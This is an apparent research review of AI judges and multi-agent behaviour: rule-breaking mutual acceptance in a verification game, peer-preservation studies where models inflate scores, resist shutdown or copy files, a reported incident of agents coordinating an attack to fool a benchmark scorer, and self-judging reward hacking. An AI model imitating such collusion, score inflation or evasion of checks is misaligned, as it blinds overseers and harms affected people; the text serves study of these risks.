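Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed a game in which two agents check each other's work over many rounds and can earn a reward. According to *PROVE* (2026), agents from ten models came to accept work without the required evidence in 93.6% of runs.

Cahyono used the game to find out what sustains this behaviour. In each round, both agents check a short program for bugs, exchange messages and accept or reject each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has seen the other's complete log, but the logs run to thousands of characters and messages are limited to 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. However, an agent earns 10 points whenever its verdict matches whether the other's work was correct. *PROVE* reports that 87% of the work is correct, so accepting usually earns the points.

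The experiment used small models from three companies: GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Cahyono saved 15 histories for each model at the point where a pair had accepted each other's work twice, and continued each history under different conditions. After a notice that the rewards had stopped, GPT-6-Luna pairs still accepted each other's work in 56% of rounds, DeepSeek pairs in 100% and Gemini pairs in 97%. Pairs that had never received a reward did not accept each other's work in any round.

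Replacing one agent tests whether the leniency depends on the partner. With the rewards stopped, the remaining agent accepted the newcomer's unverified work 73%, 99% and 56% of the time for the three models, although the newcomer never accepted in return. GPT-6-Luna's rate stayed at 73% when it was told that its partner was new, and it didn't mention the change in any of its 146 stated reasons. An agent trading favours should have stopped accepting the work. However, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini were less lenient than they had been with their old partners, so the other agent's conduct had some influence.

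The leniency looks more like a learned belief that a summary is good enough evidence. When Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faults in one agent's work, the agents read the complete logs and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. However, four of the 15 DeepSeek histories and five of the Gemini ones began with the agents explicitly agreeing in their messages to accept each other's work, while GPT-6-Luna formed no such agreements. These pairs coordinated through messages to break the rule, but their reward never depended on the other agent's verdict, so the game does not show that they would help a partner pass bad work to get something in return.

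### Telling coordination from correlation

Shared errors, favouritism towards the author and coordination could each explain equally well why AI judges often approve each other's work. To tell them apart, an experimenter can give judges the same faulty work each time and change only what they know about its author and the consequences. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

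| Change to the experiment | Shared errors | Favour for the author | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide who wrote the work | No change | Less leniency | Less leniency |
| Say that the author will never review the judge's work | No change | No change | Less leniency |
| Replace the author with one known to reject everything | No change | Depends on the new author's identity | Less leniency |
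| Say that no one will use the verdict | No change | Little change | Less leniency |

A test for collusion must compare verdicts on the same work. Otherwise, if a judge passes work by copies of itself more often than work by other models, the copies may have written better work, or work whose faults are harder for the judge to see. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting a security hole in a patch and attributing that same patch to a copy of the judge, to a different model or to no one.

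Hiding authors' names from judges can show whether identity affects their scores. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents answered questions and scored one another's answers, with names either visible or hidden. Visible names measurably affected the scores, which is evidence that the agents responded to identity, but reputation could explain this as well as collusion could. Even if two agents favoured each other, that would not show coordination, because models with similar tastes will overrate each other's answers without expecting anything in return. The experimenter could also remove any agreed signal in the work itself by rewording comments and renaming variables without changing what the code does. If approvals for certain patches then fell sharply, that would be suspicious.

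Varying the stakes requires more care, because any mention of consequences may affect a judge. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open models label 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe. They added one of three sentences, saying that low scores would get the model that wrote the answers retrained, that low scores would get it permanently shut down, or that high scores would get it deployed to millions of users. In all three cases, the judges tended to call fewer answers unsafe. The paper gives average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, but its detailed results imply falls of about 2.7 points on one safety benchmark, HarmBench, and only 0.5 on the other, WildGuard.

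The largest fall on these two benchmarks was 9.8 points, when a version of DeepSeek-R1 judged subtly harmful answers under the promise of deployment. The threat of shutdown lowered that judge's rate on the same answers by only 2.3 points. A judge that wanted to protect other models should probably have reacted more strongly to the threat, though it might have been lenient in both cases, since deployment is also good for the model. Gupta and colleagues did not vary who wrote the answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the judges would have done the same for a person or a rival model. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning found no mention of the consequences, which makes a deliberate plan less likely. But such a search can miss other wording, and written reasoning may leave out what influenced the verdict.

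The most informative design would combine authorship with the chance of a return. Judges would review the same faulty patch as the work of a copy or a stranger, and would learn either that the author will review their own work next or that it never will. The quantity of interest is

(copy, return − copy, no return) − (stranger, return − stranger, no return),

where each term is the share of bad patches that the judge passes. If the four shares are 70%, 50%, 45% and 40%, the result is 20 − 5 = 15 points of leniency that appear only when the author is a copy and can return the favour. Shared errors and plain favour for copies would both give zero. A judge that trades favours with anyone would also give zero, so the 5-point difference for strangers needs its own test.

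A judge might still play along with a scenario that so obviously invites favours, and the same problem affects attempts to detect collusion from a model's internal activity. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found that such detectors mainly respond to the instruction to collude. When they removed the instruction, their best detector's score for separating colluding agents from agents that had refused fell from 1.00 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. A convincing experiment would therefore let the judge work out from the record of earlier reviews that a favour might be returned. It would also check whether the judge becomes less lenient when that record shows that the author never returns favours.

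## Do models act differently towards copies of themselves and other AI systems?

Models often act differently when a prompt says that the other party is an AI system or gives it the model's own name, but not always in that party's favour. In one set of games, giving the other player the model's own name raised cooperation under some instructions and lowered it under others. In tests closer to judging, models have given failing work a passing score to save another AI agent from shutdown, although a follow-up found that they did about as much for a human colleague.

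Tacit coordination between judges would require a model to treat a copy of itself differently from other models and to predict that the copy will do the same. Games are convenient for testing this because every choice is a number and the experimenter sets the payoffs.

### Sharing points with a namesake

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a public goods game, which economists use to study cooperation. Two models play 20 rounds. In each round, each model gets 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it evenly. If a player contributes C points and the two contributions add up to T, the player earns

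(10 − C) + 1.6 × T / 2.

Each player earns 16 points if both contribute everything and 10 if both keep everything. But a player gets back only 0.8 points for each point contributed, so a selfish player does best in a single round by contributing nothing.

That changes if the player expects a copy to choose as it does. Suppose the player believes that for each extra point it contributes, the copy's contribution will be m points higher. Each extra point then returns 0.8 + 0.8m points to the player, which exceeds 1 when m is above 0.25. Even a selfish model should therefore contribute when playing a copy if it treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's and expects the two choices to match at least loosely.

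The players were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B. Each was instructed to prioritise the common good, instructed to prioritise its own payoff, or given only the rules. The instructions also described the opponent either as another AI agent or by the model's own name, so that GPT-4o would read that it was playing GPT-4o. In the first two experiments, the own-name description was false, because GPT-4o always played Claude and Llama always played Qwen. Each pair played 100 games for each combination of instructions.

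The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when its opponent shared its name. It covers the games in which both players had the same kind of instructions.

| Model | Common good, first experiment | Own payoff, first experiment | Common good, second experiment | Own payoff, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
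| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

The rise in contributions among selfish players in the first experiment is what one would expect if the models thought a copy would match them. The fall among cooperative players is harder to explain, because a model that serves the common good should contribute everything whichever opponent it faces. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of defection by an equally capable player. For every model except Llama, a gap of two to three points appeared in the first round, before the models knew anything about how the opponent played, so the description of the opponent must have caused it.

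For the second experiment, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name each round, and asked for a number without any reasoning. All but two of the 36 measured differences were then smaller than one point. The repetition may have made the models suspicious in the first experiment. In one game, Claude wrote that it was reading the seventh reminder of the rules and that it was playing against "Claude Sonnet 4".

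In the third experiment, four real copies of one model played together. Using the model's own name raised contributions by up to 2.5 points for a cooperative Claude and up to 1.5 for a cooperative Llama, the opposite of its effect in the first experiment. A selfish Qwen also contributed up to 2.5 points more, while a selfish Llama contributed less. GPT-4o showed no statistically significant change.

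No prompt in the study named a different model, so the effect may come from seeing any well-known model's name. The prompts also did not tell the models that the name was their own, and GPT-4o may not have known, since Lehr and colleagues found that it could not reliably identify itself without instructions. In one game, Claude took the name "Claude Sonnet 4" to mean that it was playing another AI rather than a human. The models rarely mentioned playing themselves. The experiments therefore show that a name can change how a model cooperates, but they are weak evidence that models expect copies to act as they do.

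### Guessing how others will reason

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) looked at what models expect of different opponents, using a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If the others have worked that out and guess 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 15 and eventually to 0. A low guess suggests that the player expects the others to reason through many steps.

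Kim asked 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to imagine playing against humans, against other AI models, and against "AI models like you". Each model made 50 guesses for each type of opponent. Seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, either did not clearly distinguish between the opponents or guessed in odd patterns. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, for instance, typically guessed 15 against humans, 3 against other AI models and 15 against models like itself.

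The other 21 models all guessed lower against AI models than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. People most often choose between 22 and 33 in such games, so a guess of about 20 is a sensible reply to them and not necessarily a sign of prejudice.

The difference between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" was much smaller, averaging 1.15 points across the 21 models. Claude Opus 4's median guess fell from 8.25 against other AI models to 3.25 against models like itself, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell only from 9 to 8. Twelve models already had a median of 0 against other AI models, so it could not fall further, but their average guesses also tended to fall. GPT-4.1's average, for example, fell from 5.1 to 0.9.

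Kim concludes that these models rank themselves as more rational than other AI models, and other AI models as more rational than humans, and treats the distinction as a form of self-awareness. Good evidence supports the ranking of AI above humans, but the ranking of self above other AI has another possible explanation. The phrase "AI models like you" implies that the opponents are capable, while "other AI models" could include weak ones, so a model could guess lower against the first group without comparing the opponents' reasoning with its own. Kim also warns that the results may depend on the wording of the prompts.

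The guessing game tests beliefs about how well opponents reason, while the argument for favouring a copy depends on the belief that the copy will make the same choice. A model that expected only a matching choice would have no reason to prefer 0 to 50, because players who all choose the same number tie, whatever the number is.

In both studies, a prompt told the model who its counterpart was. The results, like those of the earlier experiments with author labels, are therefore more relevant to judges that see authors' names than to judges that have to recognise a copy by its writing.

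### Raising a peer's score to prevent a shutdown

A judge may have a stronger reason to be lenient when its verdict decides what happens to another agent. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, studied this with eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. "Peer-preservation" is their term for a model's attempts to protect another model against the user's wishes.

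*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication by a different team, describes two scenarios in which a model can protect a peer by inflating its score. In one, the model marks 20 answers by another agent against a benchmark, knowing that the company will retire the agent if its score falls below a threshold. The researchers chose answers that should fail from three sets: factual and mathematical questions, word associations, and texts that a fictional rule treats as harmful. In the other scenario, the model summarises a year of the agent's financial data and gives a grade from A to C. The data show steady losses, so the company's guidelines require a C, which leads to shutdown.

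The model learns only about its past work with the agent, through a company file, its instructions or a stored memory. Nobody asks it to protect the agent. The record includes a trust score out of 10: 9.5 for a cooperative agent, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. The researchers change the record but keep the task the same, so they can measure the effect of the relationship.

Potter and colleagues report that all eight models showed peer-preservation. It occurred even with uncooperative peers and was stronger with cooperative ones. Rates reached 99%, but that is the maximum across several behaviours, so it doesn't indicate how often a typical model inflates a score. In other scenarios, models interfered with a shutdown mechanism, pretended to comply while observed, or tried to copy the peer's files to safety. They also resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present.

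Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro inflated a peer model's score by inventing technical reasons to mark wrong answers as correct. It wrote in its reasoning that this would lift the peer above the shutdown threshold, which simple misjudgment would not explain. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused some tasks, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. An inflated score with a plausible justification is much harder to notice than an open refusal, which can obstruct an evaluation but at least lets the operator know that there is no valid score.

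### How well the result holds up

The replication team repeated the experiments with five of the eight models, testing only behaviours for which the original study had found significant effects. The rates of score inflation had a baseline subtracted, which should remove at least some ordinary marking errors. In most scenarios, models again protected peers more when they had a better past relationship with them.

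The size of the effect was less stable. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged setup, its results also differed from its published ones. The replication team suspects that Google had changed something behind the API but cannot confirm this. Different default amounts of reasoning may also have contributed.

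Allowing more reasoning increased peer-preservation in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. Among Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, it declined unevenly as model size increased. The smallest model often failed to read the memory that described its peer until the team added a reminder, so some of its actions may have had little to do with its relationship with the peer. Kimi K2.5 seems to have understood the conflict better, since in 99% of the transcripts in which it misbehaved, its reasoning noted that the action went against its instructions and gave a justification. Another language model classified the transcripts, so some labels may be wrong.

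In its most informative control, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the relationship history the same. It tested four models and reports no significant difference in how much they protected AI agents and people. In a separate check, the models' reports nearly always described the human as a person and the agent as an AI system, which suggests that the models understood who they were grading.

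This result makes a special loyalty to AI less likely, though a small difference could have gone undetected. Models may instead be reluctant to harm any colleague, human or AI, especially one with a good record. They may also treat the good record as evidence that the colleague's present work is better than it looks. The inflation would then be closer to an ordinary halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the score for a particular piece of work. But this second explanation does not fit the reason Gemini 3 Pro gave, which was about the shutdown threshold.

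The replication also did not compare a copy of the judge with another company's model, so it cannot show whether copies receive extra protection. Testing this would require giving both models the same history and the same failing answers.

### The objection that the scenario invites the behaviour

Some critics suspect that the scenarios produced the result, because the models may have realised they were in a simulation. AnIntent's blog post *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* relays this criticism from reporting by Axios. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that people had misunderstood the work: "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation".

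A false score can mislead an operator whether it comes from loyalty, role-play or a learned habit, so the concern does not depend on attributing loyalty to a model. But this does not show how often models would behave this way outside a test. The scenarios give a model a friendly history with an agent, a failing set of answers and a threshold for shutdown, which suggest an obvious story. If the model recognises the story and acts it out, the rates could be much lower in ordinary judging.

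In an experiment by Gupta and colleagues, merely mentioning another model's retraining or shutdown shifted verdicts by only a few percentage points on average, which gives some reason to expect this. Their judges were different models from those in the peer-preservation scenarios and had no tools and no shared history with the other model, so comparing the two studies does not show what made the effect larger in those scenarios. If an evaluation gives the judge no information about the author's history or the consequences of a low score, the judge has little basis for this kind of protection.

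### Agents that could talk to one another

In July 2026, many copies of one model worked together, though they were taking a test rather than judging one another. OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified security flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many found a way to leave messages in a shared system. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

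According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way, and they were trying to get clues from Hugging Face's systems about how to fool the program that would score them.

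About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a single internal OpenAI model, and most or all of the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed that agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack essential context, and suggests that this may be because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks. But METR did not test this, and there was no comparable group of unrelated models. Agents did not have to be copies of the main model to join, since GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. When agents called each other "exact duplicates", they meant that they had the same task.

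Common interests probably explain more of the cooperation. METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysis classified 97 as interested in the scoring program, 25 as acting on an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

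Some agents risked their own task to help others by running experiments that could ruin it but would give the rest of the group useful information. Several of these agents believed they were already likely to fail, so they had less to lose, and other agents sometimes pressured them. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included cooperation with other agents in certain cases, which could have produced the same behaviour without any special concern for copies.

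The agents could also message one another to ask for help, divide the work and agree on a plan, so the incident is not evidence that copies can coordinate without communicating, by predicting one another. They used names to identify one another and did not seem to rely on recognising one another's writing. After an agent posted under another's name by mistake, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of July 13, at least 19 agents had published keys for this purpose, and the group had sent 429 signed messages.

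METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts in its investigation because they were too long for people to read in full. The same model had produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the main set. When analysing transcripts, it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second instance of GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the case and said that the first might have overstated how worrying it was.

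METR found no specific evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was deliberately protecting the agents, but could not rule this out. The model may simply tend to accept whatever account a transcript gives. Having an unrelated model analyse the same transcripts would help to show whether the leniency was specific to GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's reports on its own transcripts with its reports on the internal model's transcripts would show whether it was more lenient towards copies of itself.

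## What happens when biased judges rank, train and select at scale?

A small bias can decide a ranking when the competitors are close, and training on a judge's verdicts can make the judge's mistakes far more frequent. Self-preference causes only part of the harm. In training, the larger problem is that judges accept answers that merely look right. When models screen people's work, a general preference for AI-written text seems to matter more than which model wrote it.

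### How a few points change a ranking

Suppose model A deserves an average score of 60 out of 100 and model B deserves 58. If B is also the judge and gives itself 4.6 points too many, as GPT-5 did on HealthBench, it scores 62.6 and ranks first. If A deserved 70, the same bias would not change the order.

A longer test does not solve this. The table shows how often B would come first, assuming the difference between the two models' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 40 points.

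| Questions in the test | B comes first with a fair judge | B comes first when B is the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 98% |
| 10,000 | Almost never | Almost always |

A fair judge ranks models wrongly only by chance, and this becomes less likely as the test includes more questions. When a judge's bias favors the wrong ranking, adding questions makes that ranking more likely. A confidence interval that accounts only for the choice of questions would not reveal the bias.

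A panel dilutes the bias. If k models judge one another, and models i and j give themselves bᵢ and bⱼ points too many, the gap between their average scores is wrong by

(bᵢ − bⱼ) / k.

Eight equally biased judges would leave the order unchanged. If one of the eight gives itself 4.6 extra points and its rival gives itself none, the gap between them shifts by about 0.6 points. This calculation leaves out family preference and any tastes the judges share, so a real panel offers less protection against bias than it suggests.

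### Anthropic's models rate Anthropic's research

Companies also use their own models to measure their progress. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal records such as Slack messages and used a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached AL4 in 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4,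 and none was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods.

The rating model could easily confuse AL3 and AL4, which differ mainly in how closely a person directs the work. Suppose it rates one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 by mistake. If the two levels together make up 90% of the work, a reported AL4 share of 26% would correspond to a true share of about 19%.

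Constant leniency of this kind probably can't explain the rise since February. If half of the work was at AL3 that month, the same error would have produced a figure of at least 5%, but Anthropic reported less than 1%. But the leniency could have increased if Anthropic changed the rating model, or if Claude wrote more of the records in August and the rating model gave Claude's accounts too much weight.

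METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a related question, how far AI has sped up Anthropic's research. As NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided between mid-August and late October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI.

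That finding is consistent with a growing role for Claude, but it doesn't show whether the ratings are accurate, because research could move twice as fast whether Claude led 19% or 26% of the work. The estimate is also hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures such as this index. The evaluators could have people and another company's model rate a sample of the same records. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company believes other laboratories could reproduce the index with their own data and outside validation. That validation would be essential for comparing laboratories, because if each used its own model as the rater, some of the differences between them would reflect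 how lenient their models are.

Anthropic's agents also produce far more work than people can check. Mint reports that a monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. If the automated reviewer shares the agents' blind spots, people may rarely see the cases that would reveal them.

### When a verdict becomes a reward

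A judge's verdicts can also serve as the reward in training. A model writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The developer then repeats the process with new answers. In self-rewarding, one model both writes the answers and judges them.

In self-rewarding, the same model writes and judges every answer, so a constant bonus for its own work does not change which answer wins. The harm comes from errors that differ between answers, such as extra credit for a familiar style or for a mistake the judge would also make. The constant bonus would matter if some of the answers came from other models.

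Choosing the highest score also selects for error. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's quality and an unrelated error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The average error in the best-scoring of n answers is then

mₙ / √2,

where mₙ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This gives 0.73 points for the best of 4 answers and 1.46 for the best of 32. Quality rises by the same amount, so selection is still worthwhile here. If the judge cannot see differences in quality, the whole rise in the score is error.

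In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in early models. Six models translated sentences from four languages, then listed the errors in their translations and revised them, up to ten times. The models kept a revision only if they scored it higher than the previous version. Scores ran from −25 to 0, where 0 meant no errors.

In one case, a Yoruba sentence described mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4 translated it as saying that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Two revisions changed the phrasing but kept the mistake. GPT-4 raised the score it gave the translation from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score started and ended at −11.

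A graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models, before and after ten revisions. GPT-4's scores for its own work were 8.06 points too high before the revisions and 14.6 points too high after them. For Gemini, the excess rose from 9.62 to 17.6, and for GPT-3.5 from 19.6 to 21.9. The student found no measurable improvement in quality, although the text became more fluent and easier to understand by an automatic measure.

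Choosing from more answers had much the same effect. LLaMA2-7B overrated its translation by 8.75 points when it wrote only one, and by 20.9 points when it picked the best of 32. The increase was smaller for the other two models in this test.

Xu and colleagues call the excess "self-bias", but it does not by itself show that a model favours its own work, because a model that knows little Yoruba will miss errors in anyone's translation. A smaller test gives some evidence that models prefer a familiar style. GPT-4 and Gemini scored an outside system's translations too harshly, but after rewriting them in their own words, they scored them more generously relative to their actual quality. The rewriting had made the translations worse, but the models judged them to be better.

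Training can also pass on a judge's other traits. *Preference Leakage* found that student models pick up their teacher's habits from the text it generates, and *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can pass to a model through a judge's scores.

### Training a model on its own approval

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts. Zhou kept an answer key hidden from both the model and the judge, so any gap between the judge's approval and correctness would be visible.

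The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and grade-school mathematics problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and then accepted or rejected them itself. Training made it favour the accepted answers over the rejected ones. Zhou then tested it on 1,319 new problems. The required answer format limited how much the model could reason, so its accuracy stayed near 20% and it made many mistakes that it could disguise.

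After training, the judge accepted 93.8% of the answers, up from 71.6%, but the share of all answers that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. It accepted about 90% of the wrong answers, up from 65.1%. The wrong answers it now accepted were shorter and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was still wrong.

To test whether the judge's approval caused the change, Zhou repeated the training, this time rewarding answers that matched the answer key. The gap between approval and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

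The size of the gap depends on how many wrong answers there are to accept:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected.

The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − accuracy. At 20% accuracy, the limit was 80 percentage points and the gap reached 73.5. When the model could reason at length, it was about 84% accurate, so the limit was about 16 points, and the gap after training was 8.6. No such gap appeared on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model usually answered correctly.

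This limits the harm for models that are already good at a task. But developers often want to train a model on problems it cannot yet solve reliably, where the gap can be large.

The outcome also varies between runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two runs, approval did not rise.

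Selection can have the same effect without training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and pick the one it judged best. This selection widened the gap between the model's approval and the programs' actual success from 20 to 58.8 percentage points, while the share of programs that worked rose from 27% to 29%.

### Self-preference or a weak judge?

Zhou showed Qwen3-4B's answers from before and after one round of training to judges that were not involved in the training. If the model had only learned to write answers that it would rate highly itself, these judges should have rejected the new wrong answers.

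| Judge of Qwen3-4B's answers | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge became easier to fool. In two runs of the reverse test, where Gemma had learned to win its own approval, Qwen3-4B's acceptance of Gemma's wrong answers also rose, from 35% to 62% and 64%. A preference for its own work would not explain Qwen3-4B's change, because the answers were Gemma's.

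The experiment therefore mainly shows a model exploiting a weak judge. Self-preference may still contribute, because acceptance of wrong answers rose more for the Qwen judges than for Llama. It also rose less for Gemma, but Gemma had accepted most wrong answers from the start, so its rate had less room to rise. A fairer comparison would train another company's model equally hard against the Qwen judge and count how many of each model's wrong answers the judge then accepted.

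Using a different judge during training did not remove the problem either. When a Llama judge supplied the reward, the Qwen model still ended with a gap of 40 points. When the reward required approval from judges in all three families, the share of wrong answers they all accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%.

The judge could usually solve the problems, but Zhou found that it went wrong because it read the proposed answer before settling on its own. When told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%. In another version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer, which was accepted only if it matched the judge's. The model trained on those verdicts did not learn to fool the judge, which accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

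These conditions favoured the method because the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the answer format limited the writer to about 20%. In ordinary self-training, the writer and judge may be equally able and make the same mistakes, so the judge could arrive at the same wrong answer. Zhou acknowledges that the method needs a judge that can solve the task and makes largely different errors from the writer. On the coding problems, attempting each problem first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one less reliable, since most of its own solutions were wrong.

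### Résumés written by the judge

Employers can use a model to screen applications that candidates wrote with the same model. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. Models read each résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of typical length. The work history, education and skills stayed the same.

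A judge then saw two summaries for the same candidate, in random order, and picked the stronger one. The team defines bias as the share of choices in which the judge picks its own summary, minus the share in which it picks the other. If p is the first share, then

bias = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A judge might prefer its own summary because it is better, so the team used a regression to control for length, tone, word choice and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The larger models still had biases of 67% to 82% in favor of their own summaries over those written by people. GPT-4o's bias was 82%, which corresponds to a judge picking its own summary 91% of the time. The smallest model showed no such bias.

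The regression can control only for qualities the team could measure, and a list of word types may miss what makes a summary persuasive. So the team also paid 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B tended to choose their own summaries even when these people preferred the original.

This does not show that the judges favoured their own work in particular, because no judge compared another model's summary with a person's. Comparisons between two models' summaries come closer to testing that. The table gives the judge's bias towards its own summaries, and a negative number means it preferred the other model's.

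| Judge | Rival | Bias before controlling for quality | Bias after controlling for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | LLaMA 3.3-70B | 69% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 28% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3-70B | 45% | Little |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39% | Negative |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | GPT-4o | 1.6% | Little |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −6.7% | Little |

Only DeepSeek-V3 consistently favoured its own summaries, and both of the other judges preferred DeepSeek's summaries to their own. With people's choices as the standard of quality, none of the three judges showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's. However, these estimates are imprecise. The estimate for LLaMA against GPT-4o was 12.9%, with a 95% interval from −21.9% to 47.3%.

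Most of the disadvantage for human-written summaries therefore seems to come from the same preference for AI text that Laurito and colleagues found with product descriptions. An applicant screened by GPT-4o might do better with a summary written by DeepSeek than with one written by GPT-4o.

The team simulated shortlists in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on hiring. Each pool had five candidates, each with one résumé written by a human and one written by the judge's own model, and the judge chose four of the ten résumés for interview. The team reports that the AI-written résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than the human-written ones, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

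Equal treatment would give the AI-written résumés two of the four places. They took about 2.2 to 2.5 places if these percentages are ratios, or about 2.5 to 3.2 if the percentages are differences between two shares. The paper also uses "more likely" in the second sense.

The effect could be smaller in real shortlists, because candidates differ in experience as well as in how they describe it. It also depends on how many applicants use AI, since a preference for AI text matters only while some applicants still write their own summaries.

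### Simulated peer review

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a scientific conference. The simulation included 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and papers that an AI agent wrote on the same topics. The agent used two DeepSeek models. It predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, and wrote up the predictions as findings.

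DeepSeek-R1 played all the reviewers, as well as the authors who replied to them and the senior reviewer who summed up. A paper needed an average score of 6 out of 10 to be accepted. In an earlier check on 100 real submissions, this system agreed with the conference's decision 73.7% of the time.

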